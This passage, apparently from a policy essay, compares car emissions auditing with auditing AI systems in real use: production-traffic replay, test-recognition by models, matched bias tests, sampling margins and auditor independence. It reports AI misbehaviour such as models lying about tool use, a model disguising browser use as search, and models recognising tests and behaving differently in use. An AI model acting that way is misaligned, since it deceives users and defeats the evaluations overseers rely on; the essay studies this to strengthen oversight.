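These samples are large enough to expose a design flaw but not a rare fault. If 2% of a family's cars emit 2.5 times the limit, a random sample of three has only a 6% chance of including one, and a sample of ten has an 18% chance. Rejecting badly maintained cars is fair to the maker, but it makes the results a poor guide to the average car on the road.

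Testers also need to find out why a reading is high. Engines sometimes switch from their normal emissions strategy to an "auxiliary" one, for example to protect a component. Under the newer Euro 6e approvals, cars must signal this through the standard diagnostic socket. Testers can use the signal and the maker's documents to work out whether a declared strategy caused the high emissions or the car may have a defeat device. West Virginia's researchers had no such information when they were trying to explain the readings from their Volkswagens.

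### Remote sensing

A remote sensor shines infrared and ultraviolet light across the road and measures how much of it a passing car's exhaust absorbs. A camera reads the number plate, which identifies the model and its emissions standard. The sensor compares NOx with CO2 in the plume, so it can estimate the NOx per litre of fuel without measuring the flow of exhaust. To convert this to NOx per kilometre, researchers have to assume how much fuel the car was using.

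Each reading lasts less than a second and may be taken during a gear change, so it is poor evidence against one vehicle. Averages are much more reliable. If the standard deviation of the readings equals their mean, the average of 400 readings has a standard error of 5% of the mean.

Remote sensing samples the cars people actually drive, including neglected ones that in-service testers would reject. But the driving it captures depends on where the sensor stands. A site on a gentle uphill road gives clear readings but misses parking, motorway cruising and most cold starts. Remote sensing is best used to find suspicious models for a full road test, and EU rules allow authorities to use it this way.

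### On-board monitoring under Euro 7

The next standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars from 29 November 2027, according to the European Parliament. It doesn't make the exhaust test much harder. According to ADAC (2025), the NOx limits are still 60 mg/km for petrol cars and 80 mg/km for diesels, and the road test keeps the same conformity factors. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law* (2026) describes the new standard as focused on brakes, tyres and batteries.

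The important change for exhaust testing is on-board monitoring, in which the car tracks its own emissions. The European Commission's implementing rules (2025) require the car to calculate its NOx emissions for each trip and warn the driver when emissions are excessive. An "error" status means that the car needs repair because it has a fault or someone has tampered with it. The design target is for the error to appear when the car would emit at least 2.5 times the limit in a road test.

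For a diesel, that is 200 mg/km. A car that emits twice the limit could therefore run for years without reporting an error. The target is also only indicative, and the maker may use any available data or engineering method to estimate emissions.

These duties currently apply only to types approved under Euro 7. Until November 2027, makers can still sell models that were approved earlier and lack on-board monitoring, so most cars on the road won't have it for some time. The system for collecting the data may also change, since the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) included it in December 2025 among the parts of Euro 7 to simplify.

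On-board monitoring could eventually cover cold mornings, short trips and mountain roads, because it works wherever the owner drives. But the carmaker designs both the engine and the system that monitors its emissions, so regulators will still need portable instruments and roadside sensors to check the car's figures.

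## Measuring AI systems in actual use

The EU's road test moved the emissions instruments from the laboratory to the car. An auditor can do something similar for an AI system by measuring its answers to real requests, sending matched requests through the service the public uses, or tracking what happens to the people it makes decisions about. Each method comes closer to ordinary use than a benchmark does, but real requests are private, matched requests are invented, and outcomes also depend on factors other than the AI.

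### Replaying production traffic

A company has no production traffic for a model it hasn't released. OpenAI gets round this by giving the new model conversations that users had with an older one. Its researchers described an early version of the method in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out a fuller procedure:

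1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply, using fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

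The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool, before they looked at the real rates. But they had adjusted the method after the model's release, so these were not strictly forecasts.

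In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time when its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. The replay's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or about 7.

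The replay did less well when compared with the simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave the closer estimate in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. Regulators care most about those categories but can't know in advance which ones they will be.

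The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Replays therefore still test the model under artificial conditions, even though the conversations are real.

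### Traces of the older model

Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of the material in traditional tests.

In that comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations begun by an older one. The effect of the writer's style that Li and colleagues found persists in that case. When models regenerated up to nine of the closing messages, the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, and replacing more messages did not steadily reduce that share.

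The result means that OpenAI's reassuring figures come from the easiest case, though it doesn't mean that models will recognize a replay. An auditor could check whether they do by comparing replies to opening messages, which follow no earlier answer, with replies later in a conversation.

Replay is also harder when the AI does more than talk. An agent may edit files or send network requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for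 the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

### The people and harms that replay misses

OpenAI automatically removed identifying details and used conversations only from people who had let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and everything sent through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access its models.

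These exclusions protect privacy, but they also limit which uses the sample covers. A recruitment company that builds a résumé screener on an OpenAI model would normally use the API, so none of its applicants would appear in the sample. To study hiring uses, an auditor would have to run the same procedure on the company's records.

The method can also miss rare harms. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Tests that deliberately provoke such failures are therefore still necessary, even though they are unrealistic.

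### The same message under another name

None of the 20 categories concerns bias between groups of users, but a replay can measure that too. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated replies as if the user had a different first name. ChatGPT can store its users' names, so it might also have a name when it answers in actual use. The researchers stopped after one reply because a different reply might have led the user to write something else.

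A grading model compared the replies and flagged harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Such pairs will sometimes occur by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of the reverse pattern. The net rate of gender stereotypes across random English prompts was below 0.1% for every model studied. But the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2% when the prompt was a request to write a story. An average over all traffic can therefore hide a task on which bias is at least 20 times as common.

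The grader's ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race, so the results on race are weaker evidence. The method also can't detect bias against a way of writing, because every name is attached to the same text.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders, who can't replay private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

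In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that public chat data from WildChat predicted misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools, much less accurately than other misbehaviour, with errors about 37 times as large. Most of the chats are short, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting. Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error only modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

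WildChat is good enough for a rough comparison of ordinary chatbots, and any regulator can use it. But companies can also train their models on it, so it would become less informative if regulators relied on it as a fixed test.

### What companies report from live use

A company can also grade the answers its released models have already given. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company first wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of production traffic.

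The estimate is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no sample size for the traffic. Even if the grader had found no bias, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses to rule out a rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence.

The measured rate of political bias depends on which responses are included in the denominator. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 dealt with politics, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. A buyer who wants a politically neutral chatbot needs the rate among political responses.

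In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025, without starting from a list of faults. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgement more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values each answer expressed, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing", and found 3,307 different ones. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

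No person read the private conversations. The researchers instructed the models to leave out private details and discarded any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations. Discarding rare labels is a drawback for an auditor, because the rarest values may be the ones that matter. But some uncommon labels remained, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and through them the company found conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

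The values Claude expressed also varied with the request. It disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when discussing disputed events. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, mostly when people asked for harmful or unethical content. Having Claude rank its values in a questionnaire would not reveal this variation.

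Huang and colleagues concede that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own answers, and "helpfulness" was the most common label, at 23.4%. The bigger limitation for an audit is that the labels describe behaviour but don't measure whether it was appropriate. A regulator would need to decide, for example, when deference to a user is a fault.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) reduced thousands of values to four scales, such as warmth against rigour, and applied them to 309,815 conversations, which The Decoder reports came from two weeks in May 2026. When the analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, might therefore get different impressions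 of how good it is.

The differences were small compared with those between individual conversations, and the four scales captured only 15% of the variation in values. The sample also gave equal weight to 20 languages and three models, so its averages don't describe a typical user. Anthropic suggests making such a profile before and after each release to catch unexpected changes. A regulator could compare the two profiles even if people disagreed about the ideal one.

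In all these studies, the company chose the sample and the grader and decided what to publish. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same conversations. Records requested later may be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on social media with what the platforms supplied to researchers months afterwards. By then, some of the material had become unavailable through deletion, moderation or changes to account settings.

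### Testing through the public service

Auditors who open ordinary accounts can test an AI system without the company's records, but they need to use the same service as the public. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the public websites. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

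Copying the websites' settings did not reliably remove the gap. The researchers tried system prompts that had circulated publicly, and varied the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning. They couldn't confirm that the website and the API were running the same model, so the cause is unknown. Whatever the cause, auditors have reason to doubt that an API score reflects what website users get.

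Testing through a website is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits and avoid triggering their defences against automated use. At that rate, 10,000 queries take more than eight days. The model may change in the meantime, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies make many updates silently.

Regulators have begun to test this way. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared the voting advice of four chatbots with that of two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came out on top in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Other parties hardly appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). Most value audits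 lack a benchmark like the voting guides. But the guides are also human products, and another guide might have matched some voters differently.

### Matched applications and accounts

Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in one trait. In a 2004 American study, applications with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise equivalent applications with typically Black names, so the name was the only plausible explanation for the gap.

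Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that writing matched résumés by hand is too slow for testing software that companies keep retraining. Most of them work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. They had language models write résumés for 100 imaginary candidates and then add signals of traits such as age, sex or disability. Using two stages reduces the risk that the model will also change a candidate's apparent qualifications. The researchers ranked the candidates with a system typical of the industry, not one that an employer was using. Most results were within tolerance, but one measure of ranking quality was borderline even for the neutral résumés, so auditors need to know how a measure behaves when there is no difference to detect.

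Even real text is difficult to match across dialects. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a collection of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with versions in standard American English. The people who wrote the standard versions had often made them more formal and removed swear words, so a model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead generated questions in several dialects and put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which required only the ability to send it messages. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse.

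Some services respond to a user's history as well as to each message. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes auditing these services with test accounts run by AI agents. Two accounts can behave the same way but have different stated traits, so a difference in what they receive is evidence that the service responds to those traits.

Covert tests have legal and practical limits. The terms of many services forbid fake accounts and automated use. Researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious accounts brought a case in a US federal court, which held in 2020 that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal computer misuse law. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have different laws. A regulator with a legal right to test would avoid most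 of these limits.

Fictitious test data can also affect real people. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used fictitious résumés with made-up email addresses, many of which were later found to belong to active accounts. Nobody had written to those addresses, but the original data had to be taken down. Auditors who send fictitious applications to real employers waste recruiters' time and may displace a genuine applicant from a shortlist.

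### Monitoring outcomes after release

An employer can measure how a system affects real people, rather than the invented ones in a matched test, by recording whom the system selects and calculating impact ratios every month.

The ratios alone don't show what caused a gap, because men and women may apply for different jobs or have different qualifications, and a recruiter may overrule the software. Random assignment can separate the software's effect from these other causes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned 67,056 real applications to different interview arrangements. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice system were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a person, although people made the final decisions in both cases. This figure is for offers overall and doesn't measure bias, but an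 employer could use the same design to compare the gap between groups with and without the AI.

Employers often don't know which group an applicant belongs to, and applicants may decline to say. Guessing from names makes a biased tool look fairer. Suppose a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, and the employer misclassifies 10% of each group. If the groups are the same size, the apparent rates will be 24.6% and 29.4%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.80 to 0.84, and collecting more data won't correct this error. Asking applicants directly is better, provided someone other than the recruiter holds the answers.

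Complaints are another source of evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find failures from users' reactions. This works when users can see the failure, but a rejected applicant usually can't, because nobody shows her how the system treated an equally qualified man.

Outcome data can also show whether an audit was realistic. *The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that privacy rules push companies towards synthetic data in test environments, and suggests checking whether the same factors predict results in the test and in the live system. If employment gaps strongly affect who gets an interview in practice but hardly matter in the audit, the audit has left out something important.

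### Sampling error and the allowed margin

Any ratio measured on a sample may differ from the true one by chance. The usual approximation uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in the groups. With rates of 24% and 30% and 500 people in each group, this is √(0.76/120 + 0.70/150), or about 0.105. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Converted back from logarithms, that means dividing and multiplying 0.80 by 1.23, so the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

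The table also gives the measured ratio needed for the whole interval to lie on one side of 0.80, assuming the tool selects 30% of the favoured group.

| People in each group | 95% interval around a measured 0.80 | Ratio needed to show a breach | Ratio needed to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 to 1.53 | 0.27 or less | Impossible, even with equal rates |
| 500 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.63 or less | 0.97 or more |
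| 5,000 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.75 or less | 0.85 or more |

Companies have a reason to keep their samples small if regulators fail them only for proven breaches, but requiring proof of compliance makes it impossible for a small employer to pass.

The regulator should set a minimum sample and calculate the margin from the number of people actually tested, rather than use a fixed allowance like the 10% for NOx in the EU road test. A fixed allowance suits portable instruments because their error doesn't depend on how many cars a maker sells. If a regulator lowered the pass mark for hiring tools by 10%, to 0.72, a tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 would still fail about 16% of the time with 500 people per group, but less than 0.1% of the time with 5,000.

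Estimates for small groups are imprecise even when the overall sample is large. If 50 applicants from a minority are compared with 5,000 others, the confidence interval around an impact ratio of 0.80 runs from 0.49 to 1.31. Employers could pool their results, but only if they use the same tool with similar instructions. They could also pool several months of their own data, unless the model changes during that time.

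Matched pairs give the same precision as unrelated applicants with far fewer candidates. Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs, and the tool selects both candidates in 115 pairs, only the man in 35 and only the woman in 5. It has selected 120 women and 150 men, so the ratio is again 0.80, but the interval is now 0.73 to 0.88. An interval that narrow would take about 2,500 unrelated applicants in each group. An auditor can also create as many minority candidates as the test requires. Matched tests are therefore better than records of real applicants for detecting a small bias, but the records are more useful for checking whether the invented candidates were realistic.

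### Published rules and an unpredictable run

An AI regulator could publish its test rules but keep each test unpredictable, as the EU road test does. For a hiring tool, it would publish the kinds of job, the traits it would vary, the minimum sample size and the pass mark. It would then choose the specific vacancies, résumés and test dates at random.

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and its successor, although updates to system prompts may explain part of this. A single week of testing could therefore mislead auditors, so several short runs spread over the year would be better.

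For a chatbot, the regulator could publish the grading instructions and have the company replay conversations from randomly chosen days. The company could do this on its own computers and report only totals, so no official would need to read private chats. However, the company could leave out awkward conversations.

Inspectors could check for this by holding their own conversations through ordinary accounts that permit data use, and later asking the company to show that those conversations were in the pool it sampled from. If the company had dropped 10% of its conversations at random, the chance that 50 planted ones would all remain in the pool would be about 0.5%. A company that dropped only conversations about one subject, such as immigration, would be harder to catch, so inspectors should plant conversations on the subjects it has most reason to hide. As with the two-source check, this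 works only if the company can't tell which accounts belong to inspectors.

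## Who does the testing and who pays for it

Planted conversations and unpredictable test dates help only if the inspector is willing to report a failure. In European type approval before 2020, carmakers chose and paid the organisations that tested their cars, so those organisations had little reason to look for failures.

### How carmakers chose their examiners

A carmaker could apply for approval to any of the EU's 28 national authorities and then sell the approved car in every member country, as Transport & Environment (2016) explained in a briefing on the diesel scandal. The authorities accredited "technical services" to do the measuring. A European Parliament inquiry, summarised by the European Court of Auditors, found that carmakers could choose their technical service and that most tests were done in the carmakers' own laboratories. A carmaker could test a new model many times before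 inviting the technical service to the final run.

The inquiry also found that authorities and technical services did only the checks the law required, and that fees were a significant part of their income. An authority that checked more thoroughly risked losing the maker's next model to an authority in another country. Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* summarises the inquiry's hearings with the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities, and concludes that none had checked how cars performed outside the approval test. The group was campaigning for an EU regulator, but Parliament's own findings are consistent with its conclusion.

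Penalties were weak too. By February 2019 no EU country had penalised a carmaker under type-approval law. Volkswagen and Audi paid two German states €1.8 billion, but on other legal grounds. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

American carmakers, unlike European ones, test their own cars with no outside witness, but the EPA repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. This deters false reports, because a carmaker can't know which results the EPA will check. The repeat tests don't catch a car with a defeat device, because it will pass those too.

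### What the 2018 reform changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which took effect in September 2020, mostly added checks on cars after approval. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five a year, and must test at least a fifth of them for exhaust emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test 11 vehicles, only three of them for emissions.

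The European Commission now tests cars as well. Its Joint Research Centre planned to check 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013. The Commission can also order recalls across the EU and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car. Previously, only the country that had approved a car could take such measures, according to Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts*. The Commission can't fine a carmaker that a national authority has already fined.

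The reform also requires countries to keep the officials who approve cars separate from those who check them later, and it sets penalties for technical services that falsify results.

Independent groups can also test cars if the Commission recognises that they have a legitimate interest in public safety or the environment. Cost may keep many of them out, since a portable measurement system costs around €80,000, not including the hire of a car or an engineer. A separate EU rule lets accredited laboratories test cars in service. *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (Lindell, 2025) includes results from such laboratories, car makers and the Swedish authority.

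Evidence of how vigorously regulators have used the new powers is limited. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that in 2023 no car failed its standard laboratory or road tests, and one failed a durability test. The centre did find high emissions in other conditions. One diesel, for example, emitted a lot of NOx at high altitude, apparently because it switched off exhaust recirculation. The centre attributed every such case to an auxiliary strategy that a national authority had checked and, in principle, approved. An independent tester can therefore measure high emissions and still be unable to call them a violation.

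EU countries had until 1 September 2025 to tell the Commission how they had applied the regulation. Teffer (2026), a journalist at Follow the Money, requested those reports and found that only three countries had sent one. The other 24 may still have done their checks, but the Commission was supposed to use these reports to evaluate the whole system a year later.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

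Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visited three times to measure pollution and reported to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

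The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- *Assignment.* Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- *Payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- *Repeat checks.* Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically about ten days later, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
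- *Accuracy bonus.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each report has a 20% chance of being checked again, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of at least one repeat check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The table compares the auditors' and the colleges' figures for the share of readings within the legal limit.

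| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, so better firms joining the trial can't explain the difference.

The reform reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of their readings for airborne particles as just below the limit, where they would look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The reform cut this share to 39%, but the repeat checks found only 14% of readings in that range.

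About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained over it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants slightly over. The estimated fall in pollution also depends on a few very dirty plants, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers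 capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately.

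The trial didn't solve the problem of ecological validity. Central payment gave auditors a reason to report what they measured, but they still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day even if it didn't normally.

### What the diesel investigators had

The West Virginia team needed only cars that anyone could rent or borrow, portable instruments and a small grant from outside the industry to measure the excess emissions. The European Commission's own research centre had already reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission responded by setting up a working group to design a better test. California's regulator went further and pursued Volkswagen until it confessed. Outside testing therefore does the most good when a regulator has the power and the will to act on it.

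### Who hires the auditors of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire their own independent auditors at least once a year. Three firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which Albert (2025) examined in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

The social network X had hired a different firm, FTI Consulting. FTI was the only auditor to conclude that its client had broken duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to civic debate. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty under investigation.

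BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, auditors had withheld conclusions on systemic risk for four services for the same reason. As a result, a company gets no verdict from its auditor on matters where regulators already suspect a violation.

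Replacing an auditor isn't proof of pressure, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Only one of the other 18 services changed its auditor for the second round. But other audit firms can see that the most critical auditor lost its client.

Auditors hired by platforms do report failures. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that nearly all the first-round reports included negative conclusions. The leniency Albert describes concerns open-ended duties, where auditors mostly checked paperwork. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

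Value audits could have the same problem, because a standard such as "ideological neutrality" gives a friendly auditor more discretion than an impact ratio does. But a precise standard isn't enough to prevent false reports. Gujarat's auditors had exact limits and invented readings that met them.

### Independent audits of AI developers

Under New York's hiring law, employers or vendors also arrange their own bias audits. For the most advanced general-purpose models, AI companies mostly decide which outsiders to invite. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can add expertise and independence but "do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. Its members use such assessments "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when to use them.

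*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits, with four levels of assurance and deep but secure access to companies' systems. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as both verifying a company's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. That would let an auditor question a company's choice of tests as well as its results.

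A regulator could adapt the Gujarat system by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on AI companies. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests through ordinary customer accounts. A bonus for accuracy, measured by agreement with the second team, would suit audits of hiring tools if it allowed for chance differences between the two samples. It would be riskier for judgements of political slant, because two honest auditors may disagree and the bonus would encourage both to give the expected answer.

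### Access and legal protection

Anyone who rents a car can measure its exhaust without asking the maker, but someone testing a chatbot usually depends on an account. The company can close that account if the test breaks its terms of service, even where breaking them isn't a crime. An evaluator that relies on early access to new models also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, but they lack the prompts and filters of a particular company's service. Deeper tests need more access than a user account provides. *Beyond Self-Reporting*, an academic analysis of the 19 DSA audits, found that auditors had significant difficulty verifying what platforms disclosed, even though they had contracts with the companies.

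EU law offers two partial models for protecting outside testers. The car regulation gives recognised independent groups a formal role, and the DSA allows vetted researchers to get data from the largest platforms. A similar rule for AI could bar companies from suing accredited testers or closing their accounts. In return, testers would have to protect personal data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. The rule should also cover researchers the company didn't choose, since they have the least reason to be lenient.

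### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but neither figure carries over to AI. The researchers raised the central fund themselves, so the trial didn't show whether companies would accept a levy. A levy that rose with a company's revenue would at least spare small vendors. Regulators should also be suspicious of very cheap audits, because an auditor whose fee wouldn't cover the required tests has probably skipped some.

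Scarce expertise is a harder problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* points out that most of the firms involved come from financial and sustainability auditing, which doesn't necessarily prepare them to examine how platforms work. If only three firms are qualified, random assignment still gives a company a one in three chance of getting the auditor it would have chosen. Better pay may attract more firms. In Gujarat, more auditors applied than the researchers needed once the fee covered the work. Universities could also do the repeat checks, as the engineering colleges did. Bias audits would be a sensible place to start because many need only statistical skills and access to the public service.

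AI companies also have good reasons to worry about confidentiality. An auditor with full access could leak a model, expose users' conversations or help a competitor. Random assignment increases these risks if the auditors change every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would also limit how many people see its secrets. Auditors can do the most sensitive work on the company's own computers and take away only the results.

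Those precautions also make fairwashing easier, because a company can recognise an auditor who works on its premises. The more tightly a company controls access, the more of the repeat checks the second team should do from outside, through accounts the company can't identify.

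## What the law forbids: recognising a test, or behaving worse in use

Showing that a system behaves worse in use than in its test does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. For cars, whether it does depends on the country. Under American and EU law, a device's legality depends mainly on its effect, so a device that weakens a car's emissions controls in normal driving is unlawful unless an exception applies. But in July 2026 the English High Court read the EU definition, which also governed the British cars in the case, as a ban on devices whose purpose is to make a car do better in the test.

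Volkswagen's software is unlawful whether the law forbids recognising a test or behaving worse in use. The two rules differ on a control that responds to cold weather, and on an AI model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### The American definition

American rules define an "auxiliary emission control device" as any part of a design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear to adjust the emissions controls. Most of these devices are lawful. Under eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, the federal rule for heavy vehicles, a device counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

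The motorcycle version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.409-78*, has three exceptions:

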